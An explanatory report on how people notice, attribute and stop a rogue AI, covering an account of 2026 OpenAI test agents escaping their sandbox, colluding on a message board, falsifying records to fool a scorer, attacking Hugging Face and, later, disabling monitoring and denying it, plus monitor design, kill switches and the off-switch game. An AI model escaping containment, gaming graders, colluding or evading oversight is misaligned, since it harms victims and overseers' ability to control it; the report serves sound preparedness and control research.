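People can refuse to work for a rogue AI, or stop it in any other way, only once somebody has realised that something is wrong. How far the AI gets in the meantime depends on how long the whole human response takes:

response time = time to notice + time to identify + time to authorise + time to carry out

Noticing ends when a person or a program treats some sign as a problem. Identifying means working out which AI is responsible and which machines it is using. Authorising ends when someone with the power to stop those machines gives the order, and carrying out the order ends when the machines have stopped. If any one of these four steps takes a month, doing the others quickly does little good.

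### What a day's delay costs

Suppose the copies of an escaped AI double at regular intervals. After a time t, their number is

N = N0 × 2^(t/d),

where N0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time. Ten copies left alone for eight days become 2,560 if they double daily and about 22 if they double weekly. Finishing the response a day earlier would halve the first figure but lower the second by only about 9%.

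In the formula, six hours spent waiting for a manager's approval allow as much growth as six hours in which nobody looks at the alarm. The formula overstates growth once hardware runs short. If each copy needed 16 chips, 2,560 copies would occupy about 41,000, and many owners would notice that many chips were unavailable. The formula is most reliable for the first few days, while there are few copies.

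### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test of these steps happened by accident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models, working as agents, escaped an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates, starting with training runs in May.

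| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of the messages and of forbidden internet use at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
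| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it |
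| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its alert to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI's alert of 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began and 68 days after the first message. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that separates real attacks from routine security alerts helped to flag it. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

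A slower check might have missed the Hugging Face intrusion until it was nearly over. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first action to 9 July, two days before the main break-in, and most of the activity to a single day.

Identifying the AI took longer than shutting it out. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which linked the agents to it.

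OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of what the internal team had seen in late May. On 27 June, a tool raised the alarm, and responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The response then failed because the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. Two weeks later, agents working on the same set of tasks attacked Hugging Face.

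The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. OpenAI then took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to find and stop every version of the research model, although it was searching only its own hardware. By 23 July, staff had reported the model's whole family shut down, but they later found the version that they stopped on 29 July.

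Much of this account relies on what OpenAI has said. The company invited researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), however, it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The researchers' report gives a formal start date of 26 June, though nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. With either start date, the inquiry did not cover the warnings in May or the company's response after 19 July.

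### The monitors that were missing

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It often shows what a model is trying to do. OpenAI already had other models reading the chains of thought from many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the tests in the incident. OpenAI had also left out the system that reviews an agent's riskier actions beforehand, and had switched off its filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

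OpenAI estimates that its present monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch such behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar attack.

The company now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the approach taken in June, when the staff on call looked for a reason to stop the test.

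Such a rule is useful because most alarms will be false. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches nearly every dangerous run but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would see about 100 false alarms for each real one and would soon expect every alarm to be false. The rule makes them check anyway. But if each check takes half an hour, 100 checks take 50 hours, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

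An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, the agents took 26 minutes to go from first extracting internal data from Hugging Face's servers to sharing live login details with each other. OpenAI is therefore building tools that would automatically end a test if nobody answered the alert.

Exercises had pointed to the same weakness a year earlier. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) gave participants little time to respond to a simulated loss of control at a leading AI company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models.

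### What the agents wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR and Redwood Research, examined the records of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 joined the attack.

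Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had, a doubling time of a little under six hours. If growth had continued at this rate, tens of millions of agents would have posted by the end of 13 July. Growth levelled off because the agents were not copying themselves and could recruit only agents that OpenAI had started.

The agents wanted to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI also found that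 agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. Developers who can't monitor every agent could start with those that have been stuck for a long time.

Other agents did not warn anyone. Many wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in, and only a few refused. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Developers could easily give every agent a way to contact a human, but some agents would still see reporting as outside their task.

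The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people. At least a fifth were interested in altering the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsifications unless the falsified records were separate from those logs. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought, so the investigators could learn a lot from reading them.

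But many records were millions of word fragments long, and the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. The model made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Anyone who monitors thousands of agents will have to trust other AIs in much the same way.

This evidence is limited mainly because the agents were seeking test answers, not power. They overloaded an internal service until it failed, which a careful intruder would have avoided. Many of them, including important coordinators, also stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, so the attack was already weakening when Hugging Face shut out the rest. An AI trying to escape permanently would have had more reason to avoid detection, and might have gone unnoticed for much longer than eight days.

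### Late news and weakened monitors

Even when one organisation has noticed a problem, others may not hear of it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent is not known to have spread, but if it had made copies that doubled weekly, they would have multiplied about 8,000-fold in 13 weeks. The Hugging Face attack became public sooner, but Covino and colleagues think it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in American state laws.

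In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. For detection, the agents' motive matters less than their having enough access to weaken the monitoring. The login details that agents took in July are worrying for the same reason.

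Developers can reduce this risk by running monitors on separate machines, under accounts that no agent can use. They can also have the monitor send a signal every minute and alert staff when the signals stop. A capable AI might learn to fake the signals, so staff should also stage harmless violations at random times and check whether the monitor reports them. OpenAI says it is adding broadly similar automated tests to check that its controls still work.

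### Four places to look

People could notice a rogue AI from its reasoning and actions, from cloud accounts, from its use of chips and electricity, or from the systems it attacks.

Monitoring the AI's reasoning and actions could give the earliest warning, possibly before it has done any harm. A more capable AI could leave its real plan out of its chain of thought, or write messages to other copies that looked like ordinary work. It could not erase its actions from logs on equipment it couldn't reach, such as a separate device that records all traffic leaving the building. But it might make those actions look innocent, and a person or another model would then have to work out what it was really doing. The developer would also no longer be able to see the AI's reasoning once the AI was running on somebody else's server.

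An AI that had left its developer's computers would probably need cloud accounts. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how the customer pays and how much data moves in and out. A capable AI could divide its work among dozens of accounts under false names, or pay people to open them. In July, the agents stored files in one outside account and ran programs on computing space that a customer of another company had rented, so no provider saw the whole operation. But each provider would still know that somebody was using its chips, and the owner of a stolen account would probably question the bill.

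Covino and colleagues suggest that the major model and cloud companies set up an exchange to detect and disrupt agents that carry out attacks. They also want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry lasting identifiers that others can verify. If every legitimate agent had one, a power company could turn away any agent without it. A rogue AI probably wouldn't identify itself honestly, so it would have to steal an identifier first.

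Chips and electricity matter most when people need to find the AI's hardware. Investigators usually start with an internet address in a victim's records. The provider that owns the address can look up which customer and machine were using it at the time. If that machine was only passing on traffic from another, they have to ask the next provider. Suppose an AI sends its traffic through five machines in different countries, and each provider takes a day to answer. The trace takes five days and ends at an empty server if the AI has moved in the meantime. An AI could move more often to avoid being found, but each time it would have to transfer a very large file and find more free chips, which other people might notice.

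Running an AI uses power and produces heat. At 700 watts per chip, a copy on 16 chips draws about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens, and would not stand out in a large office building. A thousand copies in one place would draw 11 megawatts before cooling, and the electricity company would notice. But a meter shows only how much power a building uses, so an AI in a busy data centre could pass for a paying customer. If investigators suspected a particular data centre, they could switch off one rack at a time and see whether the AI's activity stopped. This would work well against a single copy, but if there were hundreds, the others would keep running.

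The last place to detect a rogue AI is on the systems it attacks, because the attack has already begun by then. These systems have many owners and run different software, and the AI controls none of them at first, so disabling the monitoring on all of them would be hard. But a more capable AI could behave like a normal user, change very little and put off any damage for months. Once it did cause damage, such as emptying a bank account or stopping a water pump, the victim would notice but might not know that an AI was responsible.

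An active AI would have to escape notice in all four places for as long as it kept acting. If its overall chance of discovery were 5% a week, it would have a 7% chance of going unnoticed for a year. At 1% a week, the chance would be 59%. These odds don't apply to an AI that stays on its developer's machines and waits. It opens no false accounts and attacks nobody, so people could notice it only in its reasoning.

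## Deciding to act: attribution, authority and dependence

A government can know that something is badly wrong and still not act in time. Its officials may not know who is causing it, may disagree over who can order a shutdown, or may hesitate because a shutdown would hurt everyone who depends on the system.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has simulated such a crisis with people who might one day have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran them over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October.

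Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. There were 50 players in all, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the last group, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

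In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

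In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines and isolate critical infrastructure to protect it from attack. But they did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could manage a wide shutdown. They had no list of what to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

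In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought the AI had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues report these shared preferences but not each group's final advice to the president.

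### Why the culprit matters

Players wanted very different things depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

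The United States could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help search Chinese data centres. If it wrongly blamed China for an attack, it might start a war and lose the help it needed against the AI, while if it wrongly blamed an AI, it might share details of its defences with the state attacking it. A superintelligence would therefore have good reason to plant evidence against a government.

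Even honest evidence may not settle the question quickly. Suppose officials start out thinking that a state is nine times as likely as a rogue AI to be the attacker, because states often attack networks and no AI has yet done anything on this scale. They then learn that the suspected state has suffered the same attack. If that would happen nine times in ten with a rogue AI but only one time in ten with a state, the odds become

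(9 ÷ 1) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.

After learning something that strongly favours the rogue AI, the officials would still think the two equally likely.

Attribution is hard in ordinary business too. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that several American banks cannot tell whether an AI agent accessing a customer's account is rogue or working for the customer.

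RAND's players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These steps could begin at once, but they would not settle whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner.

### What the players lacked, and what a game can show

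The players' three main requests were a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace its origin, sturdier infrastructure with backups for finance, food and health care, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Most people with the skills to analyse such an AI work for private companies, and the government would also need data from the owners of the affected networks. Players also wanted to be able to shut down particular kinds of machine, which would require help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Their other requests included a private channel to Beijing and ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to each other.

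They also disagreed about the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Tabletop exercises are useful for finding questions that a plan has to answer. If experienced officials keep asking for a list that doesn't exist, somebody should probably write it. But the designers decided before the game that the AI would spread around the world, so the players' pessimism is not evidence that a real AI could do so. The players also didn't have to deal with a real company refusing an order or a real hospital losing power. And because RAND had invited them to an exercise about advanced AI, they may have suspected an AI sooner than officials would in a real crisis.

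These runs also cannot show that faster attribution would have led to better decisions, because no group had it. RAND plans further runs in which some players may get such capabilities, which would allow a comparison.

### Automatic stops and deliberate orders

A government could avoid some of this arguing by deciding in advance what will trigger a shutdown. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, for accidents such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast. He recommends escalation against an AI that is resisting, with officials ordering increasingly severe measures and keeping each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

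In the 2010 flash crash, the five-second pause worked because it gave buyers time to return. But the wider stock market's automatic halt never triggered, because it required a fall of at least 10% and the Dow Jones index fell only about 9%. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some made at a cent a share. Regulators then lowered the threshold, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time.

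China had a worse experience with the rule it introduced in January 2016, which paused stock trading after a 5% fall in the market and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market shut, which drove prices down faster. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. An AI that knew the threshold for a response could likewise do as much damage as possible before reaching it, or it could stay just below it.

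Nuclear reactors are a better model for a shutdown system that must not fail. When readings leave the safe range, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods up, so the rods also drop if the power fails. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to work the same way, so that damage to the breaker disconnects the AI.

Many reactors also shut down only if at least two of four sensors agree. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a real danger 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system shuts down needlessly about one time in 1,700 and misses a real danger about one time in 250,000. An AI that could falsify all four sensors' readings would remove this protection.

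A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept giving off heat. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. Similarly, if an AI ran a city's water supply, people or simpler machines would have to be ready to run the pumps when an automatic stop shut the AI down.

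### False alarms and the right to override

Somebody has to choose how sensitive the alarm should be. If a stop would certainly work, it is worth ordering when

chance that the danger is real > cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping would prevent.

Suppose pausing one test costs $10,000 and an escape would do $100 million of damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 0.01%. If cutting a country's networks for a day would cost $40 billion and prevent $400 billion of damage, it is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 10%. Officials who insisted on being 90% sure would wait far too long in both cases. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones precisely in a crisis, but officials could agree on rough thresholds beforehand.

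The calculation supports automatic stops for single programs and data centres, where a false alarm does little harm. Waiting to learn whether the AI was hostile would waste time, so such a stop seems right in both of Gruetzemacher's cases. He thinks automatic stops are generally unsuitable for the most severe class of emergency measure, the shutdown of power and production, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. He allows a possible exception, with an extreme threshold, if people could no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

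Overrides are dangerous as well. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread the reactor's condition and cut the flow, and part of the core melted. It would be safer to let any trained person on duty stop an AI, but require at least two people to restart it. They should have information from sources other than the AI, and none of them should lose money while it is off. A hospital would still need someone who could quickly reconnect a life-saving machine in a limited mode.

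Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act deal with the means of stopping an AI, but several parties may claim the right to use them. A developer may want to switch off a model that an army relies on, but under Trump's June 2026 order the developer needs the government's approval. If the developer and the government have not agreed beforehand who decides in an emergency, they could lose hours arguing while the AI keeps running.

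### When switching off does harm

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (less than 1% of the world's total) at the same time. Hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The hardware was undamaged and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but people had to fix many machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

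An entrenched AI would be harder to do without. If it checked doses and assigned nurses, a shutdown would put patients at risk the same day. If it approved payments, people with money in the bank might be unable to buy food. A country considering whether to switch off the AI running its air defences would worry that its neighbours might wait for it to go first.

Entrenchment also changes how much evidence officials need to justify a shutdown. Suppose switching off a medical AI would kill two people today but 200 in five years, once staff had forgotten how to work without it. If switching it off would prevent 1,000 deaths were it rogue, the probability of its being rogue needed to justify a shutdown would rise from 0.2% to 20%. The harm the AI could do might also grow, which would lower that threshold, but then either choice could kill far more people than it would today.

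Dependence on a system can delay even its repair. According to Greig and Smalley, two US senators warned in November 2026 that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install software fixes, and that the work may disrupt essential services. An organisation that can't spare a system long enough to repair it will be very reluctant to switch it off on suspicion.

### Losing control without an attack

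In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could become so dependent on AI that it lost control, even if no AI attacked people or sought power.

They start from the idea that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, people lose bargaining power. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much.

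These losses can reinforce each other. Rich companies can influence laws, the laws can speed up automation, and AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters ask for. Each decision may look sensible to the person who makes it. The House of Lords Library describes a similar "passive" route, in which AI decisions become too fast or complex to oversee, people trust them too much, and anyone who slows down loses out to competitors.

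No circuit breaker would trigger, because nothing would suddenly leave its normal range. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, warns in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that small gaps do not look like a problem until they accumulate. Apollo Research also expects that long-term changes could leave society in a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

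One objection is that AIs that truly served their users would warn them and help them keep control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that loyal AIs could still help their owners compete in a race that harms everyone, much as a hundred drivers with excellent navigation can still cause a traffic jam. This is only partly convincing, because loyal AIs could also help people negotiate rules for the race.

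Others point out that people can keep power without working. Pensioners and shareholders live on what they own, and nobody needs a job to vote. But property and votes depend on courts and police, which might one day run without human staff. Critics can also argue that control would pass to a few rich owners. That would be bad for most people, but those owners could still order a shutdown.

The process would also take years, so voters could see their influence shrinking and resist while they still had some. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real pressure but do not show that it would overcome every law and institution people might set against it. But even a partial loss of influence would matter in an emergency, because fewer people could run things without AI, and fewer still would be used to overruling it.

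### People who would keep it running

Some people would oppose a shutdown for financial reasons. Suppose switching off an AI would cost its developer $100 million, and leaving it on might cause $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would have to pay $1 billion. For society as a whole, a 1% chance of that harm justifies the shutdown. The developer has a financial incentive to wait until the chance reaches 10%.

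Others would oppose acting against the AI because they trust it or are fond of it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly argued that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and Google fired him. A superintelligence that set out to win defenders could offer each person something different, such as company, money, medical help or protection from a rival state.

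If every official had to approve a shutdown, the AI could block it by persuading just one of them. With ten officials and a 10% chance of winning over each one, all ten would hold firm only 35% of the time. If any one of them could order the shutdown, the AI would have to win over all ten to prevent it. But any one of them could also order a shutdown by mistake, so this rule is best for shutdowns that are easy to reverse.

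Deception is harder to guard against, because the people deceived believe they are helping. An official who thinks China is behind the attack may keep the rogue AI running as a defence. The public could also turn against AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have been planning for a revolt after a disaster. An angry public might demand a shutdown that officials were afraid to order, or attack the engineers needed to carry it out.

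### Government plans in 2026

Separately from the exercise, RAND assessed government readiness in a report commissioned by the British government. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises at AI companies, and protection for employees who report problems.

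Two months later, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that British ministers lacked the legal powers they would need in an AI emergency. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao writes that the centre wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct the companies' actions and restrict access to models. Britain needs to fix both problems, because a threshold is of little use if ministers lack the power to act on it.

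The British Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from February, confirmed that the science department's register of AI risks includes loss of control. The same month, a member of parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government. The reply in March, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described research programmes but named no such mechanism. The UK Government (2026) has also invited views for a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its general law for emergencies.

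The United States has acted mainly through advice and private arrangements. In August, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In October, three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents, from preparation to recovery (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). In November, a White House task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. The law that supports such information-sharing was due to expire the next month (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

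China has a more formal structure. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines from that September sort incidents at AI services into four severity levels. But in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) find that the rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

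Zhang and colleagues also compare how quickly developers elsewhere must report incidents. The last column shows how much an AI's copies would multiply by the deadline if they doubled daily.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 2 times |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 4 times |
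| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 8 times |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 32 times |

The clock starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and a report does not stop anything by itself.

The widest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 countries up to the end of August. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks, about 40% had them for emergency response and recovery, and seven had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The survey used public information and left out military AI, so it would have missed a secret plan. It could also have given a country credit for a published plan that nobody had practised.

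## Kill switches at developers, data centres and chips

To stop an AI, people could end one running program or go as far as disabling the chips in many data centres at once. A broader shutdown misses fewer copies of the AI, but it also cuts off services to more people.

### From one program to a whole building

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions and sends back the results. The most limited way to stop an agent is to end that program. The agent can then do nothing more, but the same copy of the model keeps running and may be serving hundreds of other users. Anything the agent started on another machine also keeps running. This switch fails if the agent can edit it, so it should run under an account the agent cannot use.

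Staff can also revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. The agent keeps running but loses most of its ability to act. This fails if the agent holds credentials that nobody knows about. In July 2026, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. A company in that position has to replace every secret the agents could have read, not only the ones it knows they used. At ten minutes each, 956 replacements would take one person about 160 hours, so the company needs software that can replace them all at once.

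A developer can halt every copy of a model on its own servers by ending all the jobs that use it. It can also cut off customers worldwide, as Anthropic did with its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. But the order did not address whether Anthropic could run the models internally, and no AI was trying to prevent the suspension.

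Stopping every copy also requires a complete list of what is running, which can be hard to get. In July, for example, OpenAI spent ten days searching for its own research model.

Developers can't reach copies on other people's computers. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from the British industry body NEPIC, points out that disconnecting users from a data centre, or closing it, works against nearly all current AIs because third-party data centres host them. A copy on a local machine is harder to stop, because the kill switch needs remote access to the machine and works only if the owner hasn't removed it.

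Cutting all power to a data centre stops every copy of the AI inside, but engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards, often with enough fuel for a day or more. Cutting only the outside line may therefore warn the AI and leave it running for another day. To stop it immediately, people must also disconnect the batteries and generators, and they should be able to do this by hand because the AI might have got into the software that manages the power. A full shutdown also stops every other customer's computers in the building.

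### Chips that need permission to run

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into AI chips. One option is an expiring licence, which a regulator or manufacturer signs with a secret key. A protected part of the chip checks for a current licence, and without one the chip slows down or stops. They focused mainly on export controls and the oversight of large AI projects, but the same mechanism could work against a rogue AI.

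Most kill switches work only if somebody reaches them in time. An expiring licence only requires people to stop renewing it, and an AI that cut off communications would also block its own renewals.

The length of the licence determines how fast the chips stop. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month. If officials stop renewing them, half the chips stop within 15 days and the rest by day 30. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop within a day, but a two-day fault at the licensing office would also stop every chip, including those that hospitals use. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving short licences only to the largest groups of chips.

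An AI could not forge a licence without the key or some way to break the code, but it might steal the key or deceive the people who use it. To reduce that risk, five offices could each hold part of the key, with any three needed to sign. If an AI had a 10% chance of compromising each office, independently of the others, its chance of compromising at least three would be about 0.9%. The offices would need different software and staff, because otherwise one trick might work on all five.

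Someone with physical access to a chip might also disable the part that checks the licence. The largest gap is existing chips, which would keep running without a licence. If owners retired a fifth of those remaining each year, about a third would still be in use after five years.

No leading AI chip is known to need a licence that expires. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, rejected the idea in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* The company argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in switch. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, focused on checking where chips are, which would help people find a rogue AI's hardware but would not stop the AI.

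Buyers worry about remote switches in other products too. In a 2026 Commons debate, one MP said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). A country that fears a foreign government could switch off its buses is unlikely to welcome a remote switch in its data centres. It might accept a licence if its own officials held part of the key, but those officials could then refuse to let the chips stop.

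### Whether an AI would let people switch it off

All these switches are easier to use if the AI does not resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examines when an AI would have a reason to let humans switch it off. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to achieve what the human wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

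Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks. So it has a reason to leave the off switch alone even though nobody has ordered it to.

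Human overseers make mistakes, however. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. If waiting for a decision lowers the value of deferring by 1, deferring is better only when e is below one quarter.

A more confident robot has less to learn from the human. The table uses the same values of +10 and −20 but varies how sure the robot is that the action is good.

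| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring pays if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
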